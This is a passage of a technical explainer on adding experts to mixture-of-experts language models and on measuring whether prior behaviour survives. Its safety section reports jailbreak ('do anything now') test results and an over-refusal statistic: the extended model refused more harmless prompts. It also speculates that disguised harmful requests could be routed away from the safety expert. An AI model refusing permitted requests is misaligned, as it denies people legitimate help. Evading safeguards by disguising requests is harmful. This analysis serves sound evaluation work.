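Adding the outputs of several modules can work when the modules control different things. Zhang and colleagues combined a ControlNet for poses with others, such as one for depth, by adding their outputs to the generator. They found that they did not need to adjust the weighting.

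Another approach is to run the model once with each module and combine the predictions at the end, so that no module changes another's internal inputs. Du and colleagues did this with modules called SkillPacks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers, using two packs that taught similar chat skills instead of one raised the win rate from 16.6% to 17.3%. For biomedicine, finance and law, a second pack made almost no difference. Each extra pack required running the whole model again.

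Switching between modules avoids these sums, but the modules can still affect each other through the text they produce. WeAct's search adapter takes the planning adapter's plan as input. If a developer retrains the planning adapter and its plans change, the search adapter may search for different things, even though its own weights have not changed.

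## Adding experts and changing the routing

A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. Engineers can also give such a model a new skill by adding another expert. Switchable adapters usually stay loaded for a whole stretch of text, but the router chooses among the experts for every token in every layer.

The router is usually a single matrix with one row $r_i$ for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by each row to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

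$$s_i = r_i \cdot x, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i w_i\,M_i(x),$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. To save computation, many models run only the few experts with the highest scores for each token.

### From one feed-forward network to several

Sparse upcycling, a method from 2022, is the simplest way to turn a dense model (one with a single feed-forward network per layer) into a mixture-of-experts model. Engineers copy the feed-forward network several times, add a router with random weights and continue training.

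If every expert is the same function $f$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_i w_i f(x) = f(x),$$

whatever the router does. The conversion is therefore function-preserving, as long as the weights of the experts that run sum to one. Some software computes the weights over all the experts, runs only the top few and keeps their original weights. With eight experts, equal scores and two experts running, the layer would then output only a quarter of $f(x)$.

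Copied neurons can stay identical throughout training, but copied experts become different, because the router sends them different tokens or gives them different weights.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used this conversion as a baseline in *FLEXOLMO*. They converted a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text into a mixture of experts, then trained it on public text, mathematics, code and educational text together. Its average over 24 tests rose from 36.9 to 51.5. In a run with half the data, the average rose to 46.3, but the score on five tests of reading and general knowledge fell from 58.8 to 53.8. Starting from the same function didn't prevent forgetting here either, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each test had only 100 questions.

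Upcycling needs all the training data in one place. Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, splits most of the training across several copies of a dense model, each trained on a different subject. It then uses the trained feed-forward networks as experts, averages the remaining weights, such as those of attention, and trains the merged model on all the data. Before this final training, the merged model doesn't compute the same function as any of the models it was built from, because each expert receives its input from averaged attention layers that it never trained with.

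### Why a new expert changes old answers

Adding an expert can change a layer's output even if all the old experts and their router rows are frozen, because the softmax makes the experts' weights sum to 1. Suppose two experts have scores of 2 and 1 for some token. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third expert with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The old experts compute the same outputs as before, but together they now supply 58% of the mixture instead of all of it.

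The usual methods of adding a component without changing the network's output need modification here. Suppose the old experts output 10 and 4, so the layer outputs $0.73 \times 10 + 0.27 \times 4 \approx 8.39$. A new expert that outputs zero still gets 42% of the weight, which lowers the result to 4.84. A new expert that copies the first one raises it to 9.07. To keep the output exact, an engineer would have to subtract $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the scores of both the original and the copy. Each would then get a weight of 0.37, and the second expert would keep its 0.27. This is equivalent to dividing a copied neuron's outgoing weights.

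An engineer could also give the new expert a very low score. With a score of −5, its weight is 0.0007 and the output hardly changes. But the expert also hardly learns, like a module whose gate is close to zero.

If the layer runs only the top two experts, a new expert with a score of 0.9 has no effect. At a score of 1.5 it replaces the second expert, and the weights become 0.62 for the first expert and 0.38 for the new one. A small change in a score can therefore cause a sudden change in the output, which is part of the input to experts in later layers.

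Deleting the new expert and its row restores the weights to 0.73 and 0.27, provided nobody has trained the other rows in the meantime. Engineers often train them, and the old inputs may then move to different experts. In *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this routing drift. They observed it in an image classifier that gains experts as it learns new classes. For images from the first task, the router gave weight to experts added several tasks later that had never trained on those images.

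### A frozen anchor and a bias against new experts

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that organisations could contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Each organisation takes the same public model and builds a version with two experts, both copies of the public feed-forward network. It trains one copy and that copy's router row on 50 billion tokens of its own text, while the other copy, its router row and the attention layers stay frozen. Every new expert therefore learns to work alongside the same frozen expert, which serves as an anchor. Engineers then merge the results by putting all the experts in one layer and stacking the router rows, with no joint training.

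A new expert has then learned to compete with the public expert but never with the other new ones. A mathematics expert and a code expert might both have high scores for the same ordinary sentence. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues therefore add a negative bias $b_i$ to each new expert's score, so that it beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

In the earlier example, a bias of −2 would lower the third expert's score from 2 to 0. The weights would then be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, much closer to the original 0.73 and 0.27.

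The anchor mattered much more than the bias. With four experts, the merged model averaged 46.7 on the 24 tests, compared with 36.9 for the public model. The merged model's average fell to 45.8 without the bias and to 38.8 when the experts trained without the anchor.

Even with the anchor, the merged model could lose old abilities. With eight experts, it scored 53.2 on the five tests of reading and general knowledge, compared with 58.8 for the public model, although the public expert and the attention layers had not changed. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues then trained only the router, on 5 billion tokens of public text, including samples that resembled the private data. The score rose to 59.8. Since the other weights were frozen, the loss must have come from how the router combined the experts. With the retrained router, the model scored higher than the public model on all eleven groups of tests,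 though its mathematics score fell from 52.1 to 48.5, losing some of the earlier gain.

An engineer can also restore FlexOlmo's public model exactly by deleting every new expert, because the softmax then has only the public expert left and gives it a weight of one. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed only the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

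### Limiting routing drift

FlexOlmo's experts are trained separately and combined once. Routing is harder to keep stable when a model learns one task after another with the same router. Xie, Tang and colleagues studied this in *SAME* (2026) using LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They froze the model, added LoRA experts to its feed-forward layers and taught it eight tasks in turn.

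After each task, they ran test questions from ScienceQA, the first task, through the router. The distribution over experts moved further and further from what it had been when the model learned ScienceQA. To test whether the experts had also changed, they froze the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on ScienceQA. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, and the shortfall grew over the sequence of tasks. The model was therefore forgetting both because the router chose different experts and because the experts had lost part of the skill. Freezing old experts prevents only the loss of skill within the experts.

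Part of the drop in ScienceQA scores was superficial. ScienceQA answers must be capital letters, and training on the second task had led the model to write in lower case. After that training, 70.6% of the predictions with the right content were marked wrong only because of case. The score recovered after the third task, whose answers often begin with capitals.

SAME reduces router drift by restricting how training changes the router. If training changes a router row by $\Delta r$, the expert's score for an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta r \cdot x$. The change is zero when $\Delta r$ points only in directions in which old inputs have no component. For example, if the second entry of every old input is zero, training can change the second entry of the row without affecting any old score. SAME keeps a compressed record of the directions in which router inputs have varied so far. It leaves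 updates outside those directions as they are and rescales the rest.

This restriction does not guarantee that routing stays exactly the same for old inputs, since they lie mostly in the used directions, where the router can still change. In the experiments, the routing drifted, but much less than without the restriction.

On the eight tasks, restricting the router raised average final accuracy from 50.6% to 61.3%, and further measures to protect the experts raised it to 66.8%. But the 50.6% comes from an earlier publication, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the gain. Xie and colleagues ran every method themselves on a new ten-task benchmark, where the full method scored 46.5% and the same baseline scored 44.5%.

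Guo and colleagues use a penalty instead. Their method, StaR-MoE, adds a small adapter expert to each layer of a frozen image classifier for every new task. Once the classifier has learned a class $c$, the method stores the average routing distribution for that class. When new experts arrive, it extends the stored distribution with zeros for them, which gives a target $\hat P_c$, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

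$$\sum_{c} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat P_c \,\|\, P(\tilde z_c)\big).$$

Here $P(\tilde z_c)$ is the current routing distribution for a simulated input of class $c$. The method draws these inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real ones, so it doesn't need to keep any old images.

This penalty raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6% on ImageNet-R, a set of stylised pictures split into ten tasks, and from 57.9% to 59.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. These figures average over old and new classes, so they don't measure retention separately. Guo and colleagues also prove that a small penalty implies a small change in routing, but the proof covers only the simulated inputs and the weights before the layer selects its top experts. When two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny change can still alter which one the layer selects.

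StaR-MoE's penalty would be difficult to apply to a general language model because it relies on a list of old classes with a routing pattern for each, and no such list exists for a chatbot's old behaviour. A developer would have to represent that behaviour with sample prompts, and the penalty would protect only behaviour that resembles the samples.

*LEGO* (2026) applies related ideas to language models that are already mixtures of experts. It adds new experts, trains the model to favour them for tokens from the new subject, and limits how far the existing experts' weights can change. If those weights change at all, deleting the new experts doesn't restore the base model exactly.

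### Extending a model that already chats

FlexOlmo's public model was trained only to predict text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend a model that was also trained to chat and follow instructions. They tested their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. BAR has three stages.

1. Engineers train each new expert separately, in a model with two experts. The other one is the frozen anchor, a copy of the chat model's feed-forward network. The experts for mathematics and code go through mid-training (further text prediction on up to 50 billion tokens of specialised text), then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The experts for tool use and safety get only the fine-tuning.
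2. Engineers put the anchor and the four new experts into one model. The layers that all the experts share, such as attention, may have changed during some of the training runs, so the engineers average them across the runs.
3. Engineers freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, with examples from every subject.

FlexOlmo keeps the shared layers frozen throughout, but this didn't work for chat models. Tool use, for example, needs new special tokens that mark a function call, and the model can't learn them while the token vectors and the final scoring matrix are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of function calling with those parts frozen, about the same as a model without tool training, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward didn't improve until the attention layers were unfrozen too. Morrison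 and colleagues suggest that text prediction mostly updates knowledge, which the feed-forward networks can store, while later training changes broader behaviour, including what the model attends to. BAR therefore freezes the shared layers during mid-training, unfreezes the token vectors and scoring matrix for fine-tuning, and unfreezes all the shared layers for reinforcement learning.

Because of this flexibility, BAR lacks two of FlexOlmo's guarantees. First, deleting all the new experts doesn't restore the original chat model, because the anchor would then run with averaged attention layers. Second, BAR isn't function-preserving at the start. Its new experts begin as the feed-forward network from before the chat training, so the initial two-expert model can give different answers from the chat model.

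Averaging also leaves each expert with shared layers it didn't train with. If reinforcement learning on mathematics moves an attention weight from 1.00 to 1.04 and the other three runs leave it at 1.00, the merged model uses 1.01. Morrison and colleagues found that merging caused little or no loss on each expert's own subject, so such small differences seem to do little harm. Averaging fails when the weights of whole models have moved far apart. Averaging all the weights of four dense models after mid-training gave an overall score of 6.5, compared with 31.3 for the original model.

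### BAR compared with retraining

The overall score averages seven categories covering 19 tests. The table shows how it changed as experts were added, along with the scores of dense models trained on the same subjects in three ways. "Continued training" means training the chat model further on the new data. The two retrained models start again from an earlier stage. One repeats only the later training, and the other also repeats mid-training.

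| Model | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| + mathematics expert | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| + code expert | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 28.4 | 30.4 |
| + tool-use expert | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
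| + safety expert | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Continued training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 29.4 |
| Retrained without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| Retrained with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 27.0 | 31.8 |

BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for repeating only the later training and 50.5 for repeating mid-training as well. The 50.5 is the fairer comparison because two of BAR's experts also had mid-training. Branch-Train-MiX scored 46.7 with the same data and training stages. It scored higher than BAR in mathematics (62.1) but much lower in code (32.1).

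BAR's main advantage is that updates require less training. To add or improve one subject, a developer trains one expert and the router, whereas retraining has to process every subject again. Replacing an older code expert with a better one raised the merged model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. The chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category moved by more than half a point. This is good evidence that developers can upgrade one expert without disturbing performance on other subjects.

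The merged model is also larger and slower than the dense models in the table, since it runs all five experts for every token. It scored 48.2 with four experts per token but only 38.8 with two, and with two its mathematics score fell to 23.4, about the same as the original model's.

### Whether new experts leave old abilities intact

The abstract of *Train Separately, Merge Together* says that BAR can update experts with "no degradation to existing domains". This mostly holds for subjects with their own expert. After the mathematics expert was added, the mathematics score stayed between 56.2 and 58.5, and the code score rose slightly after the code expert was added.

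The mathematics average stayed steady, but its two test scores moved in opposite directions. As the other three experts were added, the score on GSM8K (school problems) rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while the score on MATH (harder competition problems) fell from 40.0 to 31.6. Morrison and colleagues report MATH scores of both 31.6 and 33.4 for what appears to be the same five-expert model, so a difference of two points may be noise, but the fall on MATH is several times larger.

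The claim doesn't hold for the original model's main skill. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 as experts were added. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, fell from 77.8 to 66.0, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, fell from 20.0% to 11.4%. The retrained models lost about half as much, with chat scores of 43.9 and 43.2. Continued training, which has no anchor and no separate experts, ended at 38.8, almost the same as BAR. Tool use also got worse before it had its own expert, falling from 25.3 to 19.9.

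Morrison and colleagues don't explain the fall in chat. Their other results show most of it happened before the merge, since each two-expert model already scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat at the end of its own training. One possible cause is that the original model finished its training with reinforcement learning on following precise instructions, and none of the new experts were trained this way. The new experts also started from weights without any chat training, and the router gives them part of the routing weight that the anchor would need to reproduce the old answers.

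The frozen anchor would have protected much less on its own. In the experiments above, Morrison and colleagues mixed each expert's fine-tuning data with the general data that had taught the original model to chat. Without the general data, the mathematics model's chat score was 15.7 instead of 40.9, and the safety model's was 19.8 instead of 38.1. Knowledge and reasoning scores also fell. All these models had the frozen anchor, so much of BAR's retention comes from replaying the general data, which a developer extending someone else's model may not have.

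### The safety expert

Adding the last expert, which was trained on examples of refusing harmful requests, raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. The score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 62.8 to 90.0, and the score on a set of "do anything now" prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, rose from 72.0 to 97.0.

The extended model also refused more harmless requests. Its score on prompts that look harmful but aren't fell from 98.8 to 88.0. The model retrained without mid-training stayed at 98.8 on these prompts and scored 87.5 on HarmBench, so most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests was possible without refusing more harmless ones.

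Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety because later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can't weaken it. The retrained models' scores of 92.8 and 90.4 fit this explanation, but the differences are small. The safety expert is also less isolated than they suggest, because the router sets how much it contributes to each token.

The router learned this from a small sample of the training data, in which safety examples look like typical safety prompts. It seems to send the test prompts to the safety expert, since the model still scored 86.5 on safety when it ran only one expert per token, while its mathematics score dropped to 12.2. But a harmful request can also look like a programming task, a word problem or a tool call, and the router may then give most of the weight to another expert. If the model runs only four of its five experts, it could leave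 out the safety expert. Morrison and colleagues don't report how the router handles such requests, so it is unclear whether the model refuses them as reliably. That also depends on how much refusal behaviour the other experts have learned.

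## Testing whether prior behaviour survived

Suppose that a base model and its extended version answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right. The extended model may still have lost 50 answers that the base model got right and gained 50 others. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If $G$ answers out of $N$ become correct and $L$ are lost, accuracy changes by

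$$\frac{100\,(G - L)}{N}$$

percentage points, which is zero here. To find the losses, testers have to compare the two models question by question.

### Counting lost answers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each lost answer a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of test questions that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } i,\ \text{new model wrong on } i].$$

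In the example, this rate is 5%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. Their version measures more directly how much of the old behaviour was lost, but it requires the old model to have answered enough questions correctly.

Retraining a model from scratch can break many individual answers even when the average score stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images, which would mean about 5.2% negative flips if half the differences went each way. An extension that keeps the old weights has to produce fewer negative flips than this to preserve individual answers better than retraining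 does.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained one LoRA adapter for Llama 1 and another for Llama 2 on the same task, then measured how many answers changed between the two models. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers changed from right to wrong.

To reduce the flips, they trained the Llama 2 adapter further. They trained it to match the old model's probabilities on tokens it predicted wrongly, and the new model's on all other tokens. The negative flip rate fell by 40% to 6.10%. But accuracy also rose to 79.53%, and a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that could count as flips. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently. By that measure, the rate fell by about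 a fifth, from 0.52 to 0.41, so roughly half of the reported reduction comes from the higher accuracy.

More recent models still fail some problems that their earlier versions solved, even when they improve overall. Sheng and Lu studied five updates between successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On the HumanEval programming problems included in the comparison, the older models solved 43 to 125, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

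Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, so that software could send those questions to the old model. No signal worked for every task and update. The new model's confidence identified flips well on MMLU-Pro, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly, and a deployed system doesn't know which those are. Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe. With a removable graft, this fallback wouldn't require loading a second model, because switching the graft off restores the old one.

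A developer can also design an addition around a limit on negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds a component that can only replace a trained model's answer with a refusal to guess. An old correct answer is therefore lost only when the component refuses to give it, and the developer sets the component's threshold by counting these losses on held-out images. Losses may still exceed the limit on images unlike the held-out ones.

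### Flips that come from guessing

Some negative flips don't reflect any change in what a model knows. Suppose that the 1,000 questions have four options each, and that both models know the same 733 answers and guess the other 267 afresh. Each model guesses about 67 correctly, which brings its total to 800. A negative flip needs a right guess followed by a wrong one, so the expected number is

$$267 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 \approx 50.$$

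The same number flip the other way. The 50 losses and 50 gains in the opening example could therefore be pure luck.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these lucky flips. If the accuracies before and after are $a$ and $a'$ and each question has $k$ options, their estimate is

$$\frac{1 - a}{k - 1} \times (1 - a').$$

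For the example this gives 1.3%, or 13 questions instead of 50. The formula assumes that the new model gets 20% of the guessed questions wrong, the same as for the others, whereas a model that is still guessing gets 75% of them wrong. The correction is therefore too small when both models guess on the same questions. If the test samples answers at random, a better baseline is how often the base model's answers flip between two runs.

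Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and further training, using 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and tended to be smaller in larger models. Instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers changed from wrong to right. These changes would partly cancel out in a single average over all subjects.

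### Comparing the predicted probabilities

Testers can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. This doesn't require correct answers, so it works on any text. Both models read the same text, and at position $t$ the base model gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ and the extended model gives it $q_t(v)$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

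It is zero only if both models give every token the same probability, and it grows quickly when the extended model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the base model.

A small divergence can still change the output. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The table also gives the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

| Base model | Extended model | KL | Total variation | Does the top token change? |
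|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.20 | No |

The divergence in the second row is about 45 times larger than in the first, but a system that always picks the most likely token would change its output only in the first row.

Over many tokens, total variation is a better guide than KL divergence to how often the top token changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The number of changes implied by a given KL value varied fourfold between models and texts. These copies differ from the originals in a fairly unsystematic way, much like adding noise to the weights. A component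 trained for a purpose pushes the model towards particular tokens, so the ratio may differ for extended models.

Both measures compare the models on the same fixed text, so neither shows what happens over a long answer, where each model continues from its own words. If two models pick the same token 99.9% of the time, and the differences are independent, the chance that a 1,000-token answer matches completely is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. After the first difference, the models are reading different texts. That difference may be a synonym, such as "large" for "big", or it may change the meaning, such as "yes" for "no". Telling which requires generating and grading whole answers.

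Perplexity on old text can also hide the loss of rarer facts, because common words dominate an average over all tokens. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on one collection of text and then on another. Its perplexity on the first collection kept improving. But when they gave it passages from the first collection that led up to names rare in the second, it became noticeably worse at producing those names, and it recovered slowly. Stable English perplexity is therefore weak evidence that an extended model has kept its earlier knowledge.

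### Predicting forgetting without the old data

Developers often lack the original data, so a measurement that needs only the new data would be useful. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose measuring the KL divergence from the base model on the new task. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on only the digits. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In experiments with language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

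Other studies found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and performance losses on other tasks, and describes cases where greater divergence didn't come with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six measurements for each combination of model and task.

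The relationship may also fail for some added components. For example, a model given a memory that only looks up exact phrases could diverge widely from the original model on new medical text, yet forget nothing on text without those phrases. Measuring divergence on the new data can show that the model has changed a lot, but it doesn't replace testing the old tasks.

### Comparing the internal representations

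Researchers also compare the hidden vectors that two models compute from the same text. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Lee and colleagues used it to follow the final hidden vectors during Korean training.

A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee the same prediction, because it treats all directions alike, while the output depends on the directions that later weights use. Suppose the final vector has two entries, and token A's score is the second entry and token B's score is minus the second entry. If training changes the vector from $(10, 0.5)$ to $(10, -0.5)$, the similarity is 0.995, but the preferred token changes from A to B. If training changes it to $(-10, 0.5)$ instead, the similarity is −0.995, but both scores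 stay the same.

Sheng and Lu tested this measure as a predictor of negative flips. It was the most useful signal for two updates on a hard mathematics test, but close to useless on GSM8K. It requires vectors of equal length, so a tester can compare only the old entries after widening the residual stream.

Function vectors, a method from 2023, measure something closer to cause and effect. A researcher gives a model many prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and records each attention head's average output at the last token. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replaces one head's output with its recorded average. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, that head has an effect of 0.15. The function vector is the sum of the average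 outputs $\bar a_j$ of the heads with the largest effects:

$$v = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_j.$$

Adding $v$ to the residual stream often makes the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

Adila and colleagues compared these vectors before and after training. A high similarity suggests that the model still represents the task similarly, but the layers that use the vector may respond differently. A low similarity doesn't prove a loss either, since other heads may now perform the same function. A more direct test would be to insert the base model's function vector into the extended model and check whether it still causes the model to perform the task.

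Model diffing looks for changes that nobody thought to test. One approach, the crosscoder, describes the hidden vectors of both models with a shared set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept:

$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad h_{\text{ext}} \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{ext}}.$$

For any input, most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. If training the crosscoder leaves $d_i^{\text{base}}$ near zero and $d_i^{\text{ext}}$ large, feature $i$ seems to exist only in the extended model, and a researcher can read the inputs that activate it. A feature with the opposite pattern may be one that the extended model has lost.

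Such features need checking because the training usually penalises large vectors, which can shrink a weak $d_i^{\text{base}}$ to zero even though the base model uses the feature. The crosscoder may also miss features altogether. To connect a feature to behaviour, the researcher still has to strengthen or suppress it and see how the model's answers change.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

When a model fails an old test, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may no longer apply it to that type of question. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to tell the two apart in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. The biography test in SCALE has a similar design.

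Researchers invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They taught it to answer questions about the same people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues copied the model at different points in training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Facts about the people in the first half can't be used to work out facts about those in the second, so a model that had lost the facts should score close to zero. The copy taken after 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100% once retrained, and the copy taken at the end of training scored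 96%. Most of the apparent forgetting was a loss of the link between the questions and the stored facts.

Zheng and colleagues found that the lowest layers were important for this link. Freezing them raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried without stored data reached at most 22%. This may not carry over to natural text, because in the SCALE experiment freezing the lowest three layers preserved no more English than full fine-tuning did.

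The recovery test gives a clear result because the facts are invented and unrelated. With a real skill, such as programming, the retraining examples may teach some of the skill again. A simpler first check is to change the prompt. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised in code sometimes added program code around their answer to a plain factual question, which made the answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after later training and found six clear drops in how well their answers distinguished the cases in a test. Three disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt or moved the question in front of the text.

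Users lose the behaviour whether the network has lost the underlying knowledge or only access to it. The difference matters to the developer because restoring access may take only a little retraining, whereas the network has to relearn lost knowledge from data.

Real loss of prior behaviour is more likely when a model has little spare capacity. In their 2026 study of forgetting, Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, their model of 6 million parameters could store at most 24 million bits from about 100 billion tokens of text, which would explain why it couldn't learn Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining error, which fits this explanation.

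In models with spare capacity, forgetting depended more on how they were trained than on their size. Marek and colleagues taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated before each new stage, it could still do every task. This replay reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did, and it allowed faster training at a high learning rate.

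Marek and colleagues express some of the forgetting as lost pretraining. A value of 90%, for example, means the model now predicts its old text as well as if it had trained on 10% fewer tokens. This measure makes the size of a loss easier to judge, but it is still an average over all the text. These experiments used models of at most about a billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much of their capacity today's much larger models already use and how much of their forgetting is real loss.

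### How rare a failure testing can detect

Suppose that the extended model passes every one of 3,000 tests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

Running $n$ tests without a failure puts an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests daily. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

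The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. The bound also applies only to the mixture as a whole. If the sample contains 30 questions in Swahili and the model passes them all, its failure rate in Swahili could still be almost 10%. The result gives no bound for inputs that the sample leaves out, or for inputs that a user has searched for because they cause failures.

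### Proving that two networks agree

A formal equivalence check covers every input in a chosen range instead of a sample. In the small network from earlier sections, the two old neurons compute $0.5\max(0, x) - 0.25\max(0, 3x)$, and the trained graft adds $-0.02\max(0, 4x - 6)$. The graft's term is zero for every $x$ up to 1.5, so the networks with and without the graft agree on that whole range. Between 1.5 and 2 they differ by at most 0.04.

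In a larger network, nobody can work out the largest possible difference just by looking at the formula, so a program calculates bounds layer by layer. Bounding the two networks separately makes the limit on their difference far too loose. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the first old neuron contributes between 0 and 1 and the second between −1.5 and 0, so adding these ranges puts the base network's output between −1.5 and 1. The extended network's bounds are −1.54 and 1. From these bounds alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 2.54. Tracking the difference between matching neurons shows that the old ones contribute no difference, which gives the correct limit of 0.04.

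ReluDiff, a tool from 2020, uses this approach. Its tests included comparing aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which had five inputs and 300 neurons, with copies whose weights had been rounded to 16 bits. Each neuron that can be on or off within the chosen range makes the bounds looser. The program then splits the range into smaller pieces and recomputes the bounds, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

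Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, has about 131,000 neurons in its feed-forward networks alone. Attention and normalisation also multiply and divide computed quantities by each other, which loosens the bounds further at every layer. Checking every possible prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ different ten-token prompts.

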